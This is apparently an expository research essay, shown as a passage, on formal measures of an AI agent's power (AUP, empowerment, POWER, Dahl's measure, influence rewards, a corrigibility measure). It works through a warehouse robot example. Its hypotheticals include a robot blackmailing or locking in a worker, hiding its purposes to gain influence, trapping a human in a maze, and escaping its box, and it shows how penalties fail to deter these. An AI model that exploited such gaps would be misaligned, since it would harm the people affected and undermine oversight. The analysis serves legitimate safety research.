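An agent with a cruder penalty, on every change from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent in the second and third tasks, but it earned less reward, and in the fourth it usually earned none. The AUP agent stopped moving if λ was too high. AUP also worked worse with four or eight auxiliary goals than with one, which surprised Turner and colleagues because more goals had helped in the small grids.

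Later researchers have mostly combined the penalty with other safeguards or changed what it measures. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes a version of AUP the fourth of five ranked objectives, below deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable and telling the truth. Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the comparison with a cautious default action but replaces the agent's attainable utilities with scores from outside evaluators, so the penalty need not measure the agent's abilities. For agents built on language models, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes tests that let an agent use simulated tools before it gets real ones, and guards that block hard-to-reverse actions.

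### A repaired conveyor and a hold over a worker

To test AUP on the crate example, we need a choice that changes the robot's abilities. Suppose that at first the crate is equally likely to go left or right, whatever the robot signals. In the machine version, the conveyor is faulty and the robot has one chance to repair it. In the person version, the worker ignores the signal, and the robot has one chance to photograph him asleep on shift and threaten to send the picture to his manager. If the robot takes its chance, the crate will go to the signalled side with probability 0.9.

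As in the POWER calculation, each auxiliary goal gives the two sides independent random rewards between 0 and 1, and we can ignore discounting. If a goal values the better side at x and the worse side at y, the robot can attain 0.5x + 0.5y after doing nothing and 0.9x + 0.1y after taking the chance. The difference is 0.4 × (x − y). Two such random rewards differ by 1/3 on average, so the average change is

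0.4 × 1/3 = 0.133

for the repair and for the blackmail. Dividing by the scale factor, which averages 0.5 here, gives 0.267 for both. With the same task and the same λ, the robot has exactly as much reason to blackmail the worker as to repair the belt.

The penalty is this high only because the robot would lose the chance to blackmail the worker by waiting. If it could blackmail the worker just as well tomorrow, doing nothing today would still leave it able to attain 0.633 on average, and the penalty for acting now would be close to zero. This resembles the off-switch problem, but planning nine steps ahead doesn't help if the opportunity is still there after nine steps. At Turner's 2020 talk, Rob Miles asked whether an AI that can think of a good plan for escaping its box already has the power it would gain by escaping. TurnTrout called this "the big issue" with defining power by the best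 an agent could do. Under AUP, an agent with a lasting opportunity to gain control over someone can therefore take it with almost no penalty.

### Losses that fall only on other people

AUP can also assign no penalty to an action that harms people. Suppose that at closing time the robot has one chance to lock the staff exit until morning with the worker inside, and that this makes no difference to the crate. The worker could otherwise have spent the night at home or in the warehouse. If each place has a random value to him between 0 and 1, the best value he can attain falls from 2/3 to 1/2 on average. The robot's goals concern only the crate, so its own attainable utilities don't change and its penalty is zero, which is less than the penalty for repairing a conveyor.

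Adding auxiliary goals about where the worker spends the night solves only part of the problem. If he was about to go home, locking him in changes where he sleeps, for an average penalty of 1/3. If he was going to sleep in the warehouse anyway, the penalty is still zero, although he has lost the same freedom. If he had missed the last bus, driving him home would incur the same 1/3 penalty as locking him in, because these goals measure how much the robot changes where he ends up, regardless of whether it gives him an option or takes one away.

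Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, criticise AUP and similar methods because they depend only on the agent's own future abilities. In one of their examples, an agent takes a tool from a shed and keeps it for its whole shift, long after it has finished with it, so nobody else can use it. The agent can still do everything it could before, so AUP gives it no reason to return the tool. Their alternative adds other agents' expected future rewards to the agent's own. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism, that AUP measures what an action rules out "from the agent's perspective rather than measuring human capability".

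### Why Turner expected it to protect people

Filan asked Turner on AXRP why the penalty measures the robot's loss, when a broken vase seems bad because its owner has lost it. Turner said a big part of the reason was practical, since it is hard to specify everything a human can do. He also argued that the robot's abilities can partly stand in for ours. If the robot can still do the right thing and people can still correct it, they can redirect it, which limits how much they can lose.

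This argument works for the locked-in worker if the robot can open the door and will do so when he asks. If it ignores him, its ability to open doors is no use to him. The argument therefore depends on people having power over the AI, which the AI's own attainable utilities don't measure. Turner recognised this. In the notes to his 2021 talk, *conservative agency with multiple stakeholders*, he lists keeping the agent correctable among the unsolved problems, and adds that its preserved abilities mean "nothing if we can no longer correct the agent".

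The off-switch experiment is some evidence that AUP helps people stay in control, but an agent could leave its off-switch working and persuade everyone not to press it. Turner told AXRP that AUP does little to prevent manipulation, except where the agent would manipulate people to gain power.

Turner also conjectured in his 2020 talk that if an AI with the wrong goals causes a catastrophe, it does so because it is seeking power. If so, penalising gains in power removes much of the reason to take control from people. The penalty deters the blackmail, as long as λ is high enough to outweigh what the robot gains at its task. It doesn't deter harm that brings the agent no power, such as locking an exit to keep out a draught. Turner later doubted that λ would stay high enough in practice. He told AXRP that he expected competing companies to keep allowing their systems a little more impact, until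 one of them allowed too much.

The SafeLife results suggest another reason for hope. If a single, nearly arbitrary goal is enough to make an agent avoid damage, then damage probably interferes with many goals, including people's. This is plausible when an AI and people depend on the same things, such as a clean factory floor. It is less plausible for the staff exit, which the worker needs and the robot never uses. The SafeLife experiments cannot show whether avoiding damage also protects people's goals, because, as Turner and colleagues wrote, "We neither assume nor model the presence of another agent".

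## What happens to people inside a single-agent measure

In the crate example, the robot gets the same empowerment and POWER scores with a conveyor as with a worker, and attainable utility preservation (AUP) gives it the same penalty for repairing a conveyor as for blackmailing a worker. A larger or more realistic example would not change this, because all three measures depend on the environment only through its transition probabilities, which represent people only as part of how the world responds to the agent.

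### What the measures get right

The three measures avoid the exercise fallacy because they depend on what an agent could do rather than what it has done. Ann, who won all ten committee disputes, and Ben, who lost them all, therefore get the same score. If every pattern of the other members' votes is equally likely, switching one member's vote from no to yes raises the chance that a motion passes from 5/16 to 11/16. That gives Ann and Ben 0.104 bits of empowerment each.

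The measures avoid the vehicle fallacy too, because they don't count resources as such. Suppose three shareholders own 49, 49 and 2 per cent of a company. If the other two are equally likely to vote either way, each shareholder's vote changes the chance of a decision passing from 1/4 to 3/4, so each has 0.189 bits of empowerment and a POWER of 0.583. A larger stake doesn't raise either measure unless it changes who can outvote whom. Tarsney likewise separates resources, information and cognitive enhancement from power itself, describing them as ways of increasing an agent's power to achieve its goals.

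This verdict applies to the definitions, but an estimate based on the policy an agent actually follows, such as effective empowerment, can reintroduce the exercise fallacy. It is also unclear whose ability POWER describes. At TurnTrout's 2020 talk, Daniel Filan pointed out that an agent trained to play an Atari game "is not manifestly a function of a goal", so there may be no way to give it another goal and see how well it does. TurnTrout granted that a person might not literally split cleanly into a goal and a method of pursuing it, but he still thought the abstraction useful and called it "more of a conceptual tool".

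In response to a 2022 post by Harris, who has run experiments with POWER, a reader raised a related case. A machine built to make paperclips might be hopeless at everything else, yet most people would call it powerful if it were good enough at making paperclips. POWER does not account for this specialisation. It measures what an ideal agent could do from a given position, because it assumes the best policy for every goal, including policies this machine could never follow.

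Ann's and Ben's scores also depend on what we assume about the rest of the committee. If we use the members' actual votes, neither Ann nor Ben can change any result, so both score 0 bits. The other members are people, but in both calculations they appear only in the chance that a motion passes.

### How a person becomes a probability

Write a for the agent's action, b for what a person does in response, and s′ for the next state. The chance of s′ is

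P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(b | s, a) × P(s′ | s, a, b),

where the sum runs over everything the person might do. For each response, we multiply the chance that the person makes it by the chance that the response and the agent's action together lead to s′. Then we add up the results. Statisticians call this marginalising over b. A Markov decision process contains only the left-hand side of the equation, and b no longer appears there.

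Very different people can produce the same sum. Suppose the robot signals "left" in three warehouses:

- In one, an obedient worker always sets off for the signalled side, but his trolley is faulty and rolls to the other side one time in ten. The chance that the crate ends on the left is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9.
- In another, an unreliable worker sets off for the signalled side nine times in ten and always gets the crate where he is going. The chance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.
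- In the last, a conveyor moves the crate with its usual reliability while a bystander reads a newspaper, whatever the signal. The chance is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9.

By Kim and colleagues' definition, the robot's degree of power over the person is 1 for the obedient worker, 0.8 for the unreliable one and 0 for the bystander. All three warehouses have the same transition probabilities, so the robot has the same empowerment (0.531 bits) and the same POWER (0.633) in each.

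The argument doesn't depend on the details of either formula. If two environments have the same states, actions and transition probabilities, anything we calculate from these and from goals defined over the states will be the same for both. A different average or a longer horizon won't distinguish them, because we can't recover the terms of a sum from the sum alone.

A single-agent measure treats other agents as part of the environment, even when they are the main thing in it. Turner and colleagues apply their theorems to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts try to catch and kill the player. In their model, the ghosts are part of the game's dynamics, as the walls are. If people controlled the ghosts and moved them with the same probabilities as the program does, the player's POWER would be the same.

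The sum also requires those probabilities to stay fixed, but people's behaviour often changes. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that when several agents learn at once, the environment is "nonstationary from the perspective of each learner". A worker who finds that the robot's orders make his day longer may stop following them. We could add his past experience to the state, just as we could track a machine's wear by counting its loads, but we would then need a model of how he learns.

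### Adding the person to the state

The obvious reply is that we left the worker out of the state and should put him back in. Suppose the final state records what the person did as well as where the crate ended up. The robot's scores are then:

| Person in the warehouse | Degree of the robot's power over him | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient worker, faulty trolley | 1 | 1 bit | 0.651 |
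| Unreliable worker | 0.8 | 0.531 bits | 0.633 |
| Bystander | 0 | 0.531 bits | 0.633 |

The extra detail separates the obedient worker from the others, because the robot now fully controls one part of the final state. But it doesn't separate the unreliable worker from the bystander, even though the robot has a lot of power over that worker and none over the bystander.

Even the difference that does appear does not depend on the worker being a person. If we replace the obedient worker with a switch that always turns to the signalled side and a belt that slips one time in ten, the robot's empowerment is still 1 bit and its POWER is still 0.651. The values stay the same because we have only renamed a state, from "worker sets off left" to "switch turns left", and neither measure depends on the names of states.

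In every environment, renaming the states leaves empowerment unchanged as long as no two states share a name, because learning the signal still reduces our uncertainty about the final state by the same amount. Renaming also leaves POWER unchanged when every state gets an independent reward from the same distribution, because the distribution of goals stays the same. For every model of a person, we can describe a machine with the same probabilities. So although adding more about the person to the state can change the score, it changes the machine's score by the same amount.

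We can avoid this problem by giving up the neutral distribution of goals. If every goal concerns only what the person does, with an independent reward for each thing he might do, the robot's POWER is 0.667 with the obedient worker, 0.633 with the unreliable one and 0.5 with the bystander. This is the right order, but we get it only because we already knew which part of the state described a person and chose goals about that part. Goals about the switch would also give 0.667. Some other measures make this choice in their definitions, which directly use the agent's effect on another agent's actions.

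### Resistance, alternatives and suspicion

Marginalising also removes information about whether people help the agent or oppose it, which Abizadeh's analysis of social power records separately. Suppose the conveyor never fails, but a protester grabs every crate and drags one in ten to the wrong side. The crate again reaches the signalled side with probability 0.9. The robot's score is the same whether the person in the warehouse is a helper, a bystander or an opponent who usually fails.

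The transition probabilities in the crate example also don't show what the worker would otherwise have done. They cover the signals "left" and "right" but not silence. If nobody signalled, he might carry every crate to the left anyway, like the drivers who would have kept to the right without Dahl's command, or he might go home. We could add silence as a third action, much as AUP includes doing nothing, but that still wouldn't show what he would do if there were no robot, since he may be standing by the crate only because he expects an order.

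People also respond to what they think someone is trying to achieve. An MDP can't represent this unless its state includes the person's beliefs, because its transition probabilities don't depend on the agent's goal. Suppose the worker follows the robot's signal nine times in ten when he thinks its purpose is harmless, but is equally likely to obey it or do the opposite when he suspects its purpose. If he would suspect half of the robot's possible goals, its average score is 0.633 for the goals he trusts and 0.5 for the rest, or 0.567 overall.

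A worker who obeyed 70 per cent of the time, whatever the goal, would also give an average of 0.567. The average therefore doesn't show that the robot's signals are useless for exactly the goals that people distrust. If the robot learned to hide its purposes, its score would rise to 0.633 for every goal. This change would look the same in the transition probabilities as a repair that made a conveyor more reliable.

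Turner and colleagues' theorems are about "power over the environment", and they acknowledge that they have no formal account yet of whether, or under what conditions, seeking POWER tends to leave other agents with less power. They only conjecture that AI systems will gather resources at other agents' expense.

### A POWER score for every player

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (midco and TurnTrout, 2021) was the first attempt to extend POWER to several agents. Jacob Stavrianos, whose username is midco, did the work with Turner as his mentor.

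TurnTrout first thought that power in a group might be the ability to enforce your will "even against the best efforts of the other players". This is close to Weber's definition, and it would distinguish the worker from the conveyor. A worker who knew the robot's goal and did his best to frustrate it would always put the crate on the worse side, leaving the robot with an average of 1/3. A conveyor makes no effort, so the robot would keep its 0.633. As with Dowding's definition, the robot would score lower with the worker, the only version where it has power over anyone.

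TurnTrout decided that this "wasn't quite right". He and midco instead measure how well a player could do if everybody else kept to their present strategies. Each player privately learns its own goal, and then all of them choose an action at the same time. Player i's POWER is

POWER(i, σ) = E[max fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)].

Here tᵢ is the player's goal, aᵢ is its action, and σ₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies. The function f gives the player's expected reward, the maximum is over its possible actions, and E is the average over its possible goals.

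midco and TurnTrout illustrate this with a team project. Your POWER is highest if your teammates ask what you want and carry it out without fail, and lowest if they do whatever you least want. Usually they have goals of their own that partly match yours.

Their main theorem covers constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is a loss to the others. In these games, the sum of the players' POWER scores is at least that total, and equals it only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

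Suppose a goalkeeper saves every shot on the side she dives to and no others. A save is worth 1 to her, and a goal is worth 1 to the striker. If both always choose the left, she saves every shot and has a POWER of 1. The striker also has a POWER of 1, because he would score every time if he switched to the right. Their POWER scores add up to 2. If both choose sides at random, neither can expect more than 0.5 by changing strategy, so their POWER scores add up to 1.

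The proof generalises this. A player's best action is worth at least as much as the one they take, so each POWER score is at least the player's actual average reward. Those rewards add up to the fixed total, so the scores add up to at least that total, and any excess comes from mistakes. The striker's mistake counts in the keeper's score because she profits from it, and again in his own because he could correct it.

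Readers disagreed about how much this shows. One reader, adamShimi, thought it obvious that when some players play better, the others have less chance of getting what they want. TurnTrout replied that he had at first expected the scores always to add up to the same total, and that he wanted a proof of the intuition that when goals conflict, one agent's gain in power must eventually be another's loss. Daniel Kokotajlo found it odd that total POWER is greater the worse everybody plays. This is less odd given that each score holds everyone else's strategy fixed. The keeper and the striker could each win, but not both at once, so the total isn't power that the players could use together.

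For games that aren't constant-sum, midco called the link between one player's gain and another's loss a conjecture. Even in constant-sum games, the theorem is about how well each player could do, not who controls whom. We calculate f by averaging over what the other players might do, the same marginalisation as before. You get the same score whether your teammates take your orders or their goals always happen to match yours, although Barry would call the second situation luck.

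The definition holds other agents' strategies fixed, so it also excludes some of the clearest cases of power-over, in which one agent changes another's strategy. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver is convinced that the other will tear off her steering wheel, he swerves. TurnTrout described this as "a kind of power over other reasoners" but left it outside the scope of the work.

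midco tried another approach in *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, an informal post that measures how far a variable, such as a player's action, shifts the expected value of some chosen outcome. In one example, a referee tosses a coin, everyone shouts the result, and everyone wins if it is heads. Players who shout "heads" always win, but the measure attributes the win to the coin, because it determines what they shout.

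By the same reasoning, a worker who always did what the signal said would have no IMPACT on the crate, which seems right for someone who only carries out orders. A perfectly reliable conveyor would have none either. A robot that always signalled "left" would also have none, because its action never varies. IMPACT depends on the strategies players actually follow, so we would commit the exercise fallacy if we took it as a measure of power.

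### A human and an AI on a grid

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) extends POWER to a simulated human and a simulated AI that share an environment and move many times. The human first learns the best policy for each of many possible goals while the AI moves at random. Harris and simonsdsuo then freeze the human's policies, and the AI learns the best policy for each of its own goals against each frozen policy.

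They chose this order because they expect a powerful AI to learn so much faster than people that, from its point of view, people hardly change. The order also gives POWER a single value, which it would lack if both agents kept adapting to each other, because they could then settle into any of several equilibria.

Write π_H for the human's frozen policy and π_A for the AI's. The two scores are

POWER_H(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V_H(s | π_H, π_A) − R_H(s)]

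POWER_A(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V_A(s | π_A, π_H) − R_A(s)],

where V is the total discounted reward an agent expects when both follow these policies. The average is over pairs of goals, one for each agent. Apart from the second agent, this is the single-agent formula.

However, the two scores measure slightly different things, because the AI follows the best policy available to it, while the human keeps the policy that was best before the AI started pursuing goals. The human's score therefore leaves out anything the human could gain by adapting. This brings back part of the exercise fallacy and understates the power of a person who could adapt.

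In the crate example, suppose the worker has his own goals about the crate and can carry it wherever he likes. On midco and TurnTrout's definition, his POWER is 2/3, more than the robot's 0.633, because he could stop obeying. If we instead freeze his policy at obeying a robot whose goals are unrelated to his, he scores 0.5. We can't tell from either number that he takes orders, since a worker who gives orders to someone else could also score 2/3, and a passer-by who can't touch the crate would also score 0.5.

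The first experiment used a grid of nine cells. Each agent could stay put or move to a neighbouring cell. The two could share a cell, so there were 81 joint positions, and each agent had a separate random reward for each. As Harris and simonsdsuo point out, the agents can therefore affect each other without touching. When the AI moves, all the rewards within the human's reach change.

The researchers calculated both agents' POWER scores at each joint position, then correlated the scores across all positions. A positive correlation means that positions good for one agent tend to be good for the other.

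| How the two agents' goals are related | Correlation between their POWER scores |
|---|---|
| Always identical | 1 |
| Identical about a fifth of the time, otherwise independent | About 0 |
| Always independent | About −0.5 |

When the human and the AI had identical goals, the human gained from the AI's freedom of movement. The human's POWER was 0.921 in a corner with the AI in the centre, and slightly lower, at 0.914, when their positions were reversed. When their goals were independent, the human had the least POWER when the AI had the most options. Harris and simonsdsuo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default", because the agents want different positions even though their goals don't set them against each other. The AI's own POWER hardly depended on where the human stood, because it could exploit the human's frozen policy almost perfectly.

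They then moved the agents to a 31-cell maze, kept their goals independent, and tried a rule that the two could not share a cell.

| Discount rate γ | Correlation if agents can share a cell | Correlation if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, because they got in each other's way when side by side and both did better apart. It increased the conflict between far-sighted agents. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was inside a dead-end corridor in one corner of the maze and the AI was close enough to block the way out, and the human's POWER was low in those positions. This effect appeared fairly abruptly once γ rose above about 0.9.

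Harris noted in a reply to a reader that the AI generally preferred to keep its own options open rather than shut the human in, because shutting the human in required it to stand at the mouth of the corridor. It valued having the option to shut the human in more than using it.

Harris and simonsdsuo say their conclusions rest on "anecdotal examples" from a few of the hundreds of experiments they ran. They also caution that real rewards are sparser than the uniform random ones they used. Harris later announced the release of the code as POWERplay, so other researchers can check how much the results depend on such choices.

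### Power-over, or two linked amounts of power-to?

These experiments measure two amounts of power-to and how they vary together. They improve on the single-agent measures, which count a person's losses only if those losses affect the AI. If an AI locked the staff exit with a worker inside, a score for the worker's own goals could fall while the AI's score stayed the same.

A negative correlation is still not evidence of control. Two hermits who share a spring might each do better where the other does worse, even though neither controls the other. A positive correlation doesn't rule out control either. When the agents have identical goals, the correlation is 1 even if the AI decides everything that happens to the human. The two scores would also rise together where power-over benefits the people subject to it.

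The blocked corridor comes closest to a measurement of power-over. An agent that can shut another in has what Russell called direct physical power over the body, and the AI's score is highest where it has this option. But this is probably because the AI's rewards depend on the human's position as well as its own. Holding the human in place helps the AI reach the joint positions that earn reward, much as the ability to push a box raised the empowerment of Klyubin and colleagues' agent. The AI's score would be the same if the human were replaced by a box that moved around the maze with the same probabilities.

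The AI may have had another kind of power over the human. The human's frozen policy takes both agents' positions into account, so the AI can influence where the human goes next by choosing where to stand. If it does, it gets the human to do something the human would not otherwise do, which is power-over in Dahl's sense. The AI's POWER already includes any benefit it gets from this, along with what it gains from its own freedom of movement. To separate the two, Harris and simonsdsuo would have to compare how the human moves from the same starting position when the AI has two different goals.

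## Measures of influence over another agent's actions

Comparing what people do after two different actions by somebody else is an old method in political science. In *The Concept of Power*, Dahl turned his definition into a formula for how much power A has over B. For an action w by A and a response x by B, it is

M = P(B does x | A does w) − P(B does x | A does not do w).

Suppose the Senate votes to raise taxes with probability 0.4 if the President appeals for it on television, and with probability 0.1 if he doesn't. The President's power over the Senate by this means is the difference, 0.3. This measure, M, is 1 if one agent, A, can always get another agent, B, to do something B would otherwise never do, and 0 if A's action makes no difference.

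In the crate example, the worker carries the crate left with probability 0.9 after the order "left" and 0.1 after "right", so M is 0.8. Dahl requires B to be a person or a group of people, so the formula does not apply to the conveyor, even though the same subtraction with the conveyor's probabilities would also give 0.8. This requirement, rather than the arithmetic, separates the two versions, so somebody has to decide beforehand which things in the warehouse can be B.

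M also depends on what A would do instead of w. The figure of 0.8 comes from comparing the orders "left" and "right". Suppose the robot could also stay silent, and the worker carried nine crates in ten to the left when he heard nothing. Compared with silence, the order "left" would then have an M of 0 and the order "right" an M of 0.8.

In Dahl's own example, a student called Jones has a 1 per cent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it, the chance is still 1 per cent, so M is 0. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 per cent, and M is 0.98. Someone who knew only about the polite request would badly underestimate Dahl's power over Jones.

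M can also be negative. If the son in Dahl's example goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay home and mow the lawn, and would otherwise have stayed, M is −1. Riker (1964) points out in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* that this is still a form of control, because a father who expects the reaction can ask for the opposite of what he wants. For the contrary worker, who usually does the opposite of what the robot signals, M is −0.8.

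Riker compared five formal definitions of power and found that some measure influence over outcomes and others measure influence over people. He imagined three people who have equal chances of determining an outcome and no influence on each other. Each has a third of the power under Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik's voting index, but none under Dahl's formula.

Applying the formula to records is harder. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. They had no record of what each senator did before a vote, so they used the votes themselves. Dahl saw that a "chameleon" who always guessed how the majority would vote and joined it would rank highest without influencing anyone.

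### The social influence reward

AI researchers came to a similar comparison when they wanted learning agents to coordinate. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents an extra reward for influencing what other agents did. After each action, the program considers counterfactual actions, which are things the influencer could have done instead, and works out how the other agent would have responded to each. It averages these responses, giving more weight to the actions the influencer was more likely to take. The reward is the distance between this average and the other agent's response to what the influencer really did:

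influence of a = Σ P(b | a) × log2 [P(b | a) / P(b)].

Here a is the influencer's action, the sum runs over the other agent's possible actions b, and P(b) is the averaged probability of b.

Suppose the robot is equally likely to give either order. The worker then carries the crate left half the time on average, and nine times in ten after "left". The influence of the order "left" is

0.9 × log2 (0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log2 (0.1/0.5) = 0.531 bits,

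and the order "right" has the same influence. With the conveyor there is no other agent, so there is no influence to reward. The figure equals the robot's empowerment because, as Jaques and colleagues prove, the reward averages out to the mutual information between the two agents' actions. In this example the worker's action and the crate's position are the same thing.

They tested the reward in two games for five agents, in which each apple an agent collects is worth 1 point. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if agents pick them too fast. In both games, an agent does better in the short run by leaving the work or the restraint to others, but all of them do better if they cooperate. The table gives the total reward of all five agents at the end of training:

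| Type of agent | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity-averse agents (an earlier method) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, with each agent learning to predict the others | 392 | 588 |

All three versions of the influence reward beat ordinary learning. The earlier method, which penalises agents when their rewards differ too much from the group's, beat two of the three versions in Cleanup and one in Harvest. But unlike the influence reward, it requires agents to know each other's rewards.

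In one game of Cleanup, the influencer learned to move only when it was going after an apple. An agent that couldn't see the apples could tell from this whether there were any, and adjusted its plans. In another test, one agent was stuck in a box that only the other could open, and the other could collect as many apples as it liked without helping. An ordinary learner never opened the box, but an agent with the influence reward opened it in 88 per cent of attempts, since an agent that is free to move has more ways to react.

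### Influence used and influence available

The influence reward depends on how often the influencer takes each action. If the robot always signals "left", the worker's average behaviour is the same as his behaviour after "left", so the influence is zero, even though he would obey "right" just as reliably. If the robot signals "left" 80 per cent of the time, it gets 0.116 bits for "left" and 1.32 bits for "right". This dependence may help agents to learn, but using the reward to measure power commits the exercise fallacy.

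We can repair the measure by taking the maximum over everything the robot could do, as empowerment does. The result is the capacity of the channel from the robot's actions to the worker's actions:

max I(A; B),

where A is the robot's action, B is the worker's, and the maximum is over all the probabilities with which the robot could choose its orders. The robot now gets 0.531 bits with the worker, whatever it usually signals.

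van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, used this measure to train agents. They adapted it from the transfer empowerment of Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani (2017), which measures how far one agent's actions can determine what another agent's sensors register later. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, a 2018 paper on computer-game opponents, also uses the sensor version. According to Jaques and colleagues, the characters it produced mostly just stayed near the player.

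An agent's measured power over a person depends on whether the outcome is what the person senses or what the person does. If a bystander in the warehouse puts down his newspaper and watches the crate, the robot has 0.531 bits of transfer empowerment over what he sees, even though he does nothing to further the robot's goal. If the outcome is his action, the robot's score is zero. Van der Heiden and colleagues explain that an agent can influence another agent's actions only through that other agent's decisions.

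The new measure also separates the warehouses that single-agent empowerment and POWER could not tell apart:

| Who is in the warehouse | Dahl's M | Influence if both orders are equally likely | Influence if the robot always signals "left" | Capacity from orders to actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient worker with a faulty trolley | 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Unreliable worker | 0.8 | 0.531 bits | 0 bits | 0.531 bits |
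| Contrary worker | −0.8 | 0.531 bits | 0 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Bystander | 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

van der Heiden and colleagues had a practical reason for preferring the maximum. An agent can collect the influence reward only if it keeps varying what it does, which gets in the way once it has found a good strategy. In one of their tests, a speaker sends messages to guide a listener to a target. With three targets and three messages, the listener arrived 91 per cent of the time with transfer empowerment and 88 per cent with the influence reward, while a standard method with neither managed 92 per cent. They then made the task harder, with six targets, five messages and obstacles that only the speaker could see. The success rates were now 61 per cent with transfer empowerment, 32 per cent with the influence reward and 41 per cent with neither.

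Training in this test rewarded the listener for being responsive to the speaker. The speaker gained power over the listener because this training changed the listener. An AI company could similarly gain power over its users, without changing its product, if they became more willing to follow its advice.

### Force and outcomes for others

A measure that counts only influence through another agent's decisions leaves out force, such as a guard carrying a struggling prisoner back to his cell. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) rewards an agent for its effect on another agent's next state, which would include the prisoner being carried. But this measure also counts changes that merely happen to someone. If the bystander's state included what he saw, the robot would get credit for changing his view of the crate.

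*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) measures an agent's power over others by the number of outcomes she can impose on them, given their preferences. Suppose three flatmates choose bedrooms in turn, and all of them prefer larger rooms. The first to choose can leave the others with the large and medium rooms, the large and small ones, or the medium and small ones, so her power over them is three. The last to choose cannot affect what the others get. The paper measures an agent's freedom separately, by the number of outcomes she can get for herself. The first flatmate's freedom is also three, since she can take any room.

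An agent is called "bossy" if it can change someone else's outcome without changing its own. The first flatmate isn't bossy, because she can change the others' rooms only by taking a different one herself. The robot that locks the staff exit with the worker inside is bossy, because it changes where he spends the night and loses nothing by it. Attainable utility preservation gave that action no penalty.

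### One agent's power is another's responsiveness

Abel and colleagues proved that an agent's plasticity, or how much its observations can influence its behaviour, equals the empowerment of its environment. If the environment is a second agent and each observes the other's actions, the first agent's empowerment equals the second agent's plasticity.

They illustrate this with a poker game between Alice and Bob. If Alice wins more chips, she can make a wider range of bets, so she has more ways to influence Bob. His plasticity can rise too, because he has more to react to, although his way of playing hasn't changed.

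The proof concerns the actual behavior of a particular pair of agents, so it covers only the influence that actually occurs between them. If the robot always signals "left", its empowerment over the worker and the worker's plasticity are both zero in this sense. To measure the influence the robot could have, we take the maximum over all the ways it could behave. Empowerment and plasticity are still equal, because both are the same maximum. In the crate example, both are 0.531 bits.

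Abel and colleagues also prove that the sum of an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same period can't exceed a limit set by the length of the exchange and the number of signals available. Two agents therefore share a limited capacity to influence each other, and if one uses all of it, the other has no influence. Below the limit, both can gain influence at once, so the theorem doesn't imply that every increase in an AI's influence over people reduces their influence over the AI.

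This theory does not distinguish people from machines. Agents and environments are both rules that turn a history of signals into the next signal, and Abel and colleagues point out that swapping the labels turns one into the other. A conveyor that responds to the robot has plasticity just as the worker does. Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has both plasticity and empowerment, but this criterion doesn't separate the worker from the conveyor. Both are agents if the robot makes several moves and responds to where the crates end up, and neither is if the robot makes only one move, because then neither can influence what it does next.

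### Changing a policy

A person who can get an AI system to do one thing differently has less lasting power over it than a person who can change how it behaves from then on. In 2021 Turner proposed a measure of the second kind of power, as part of his work on corrigibility, an AI system's openness to correction by people. It is

max I(π_H; π_AI),

where π_H is the human's policy now and π_AI is the AI's policy at some later time. The calculation takes the AI's present policy and the state of the world as given. The maximum is over the probabilities of all the policies the human could realistically think of.

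If a human can reprogram a robot to go to any of three rooms, the measure is log2 3 = 1.58 bits. It falls to 1 bit if only two of these changes are possible, and to zero if the robot disables the controls first. A robot that jumps left whenever the human does wouldn't score highly for that, because the human has changed its movements but not its policy. The measure is also zero if the AI manipulates people into all installing the same policy, whatever they wanted before.

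Like empowerment, the measure counts trivial changes as much as important ones. A choice among a hundred harmful policies would score 6.64 bits, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two good ones. An AI that reliably adopted the opposite of the policy people asked for could score as well as an obedient one. Turner offered the measure as a partial description of corrigibility and warned that having a capable AI optimise it would be unsafe.

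We could also reverse the direction and measure how far an AI can change a person's policy. This would distinguish a worker who obeys one order from one who comes to rely on the robot for every decision. Abel and colleagues suggest a similar variant of plasticity, in which observations influence an agent's choice of policy instead of its next action. This would be difficult to estimate for people, because nobody can inspect a person's policy the way a programmer can inspect a robot's.

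### Culp's extension of Dahl

Gatlen Culp, a student at MIT, extended Dahl's formula in *Mathematical Foundations for Power Analysis*, the result of a six-day research sprint. Dahl's version compares doing something with not doing it, while Culp's allows for many possible actions and several agents acting at once. Culp also adds measures for comparing rivals and for coalitions. He describes the work as exploratory and partly abandoned, and warns that some of its proofs may be wrong.

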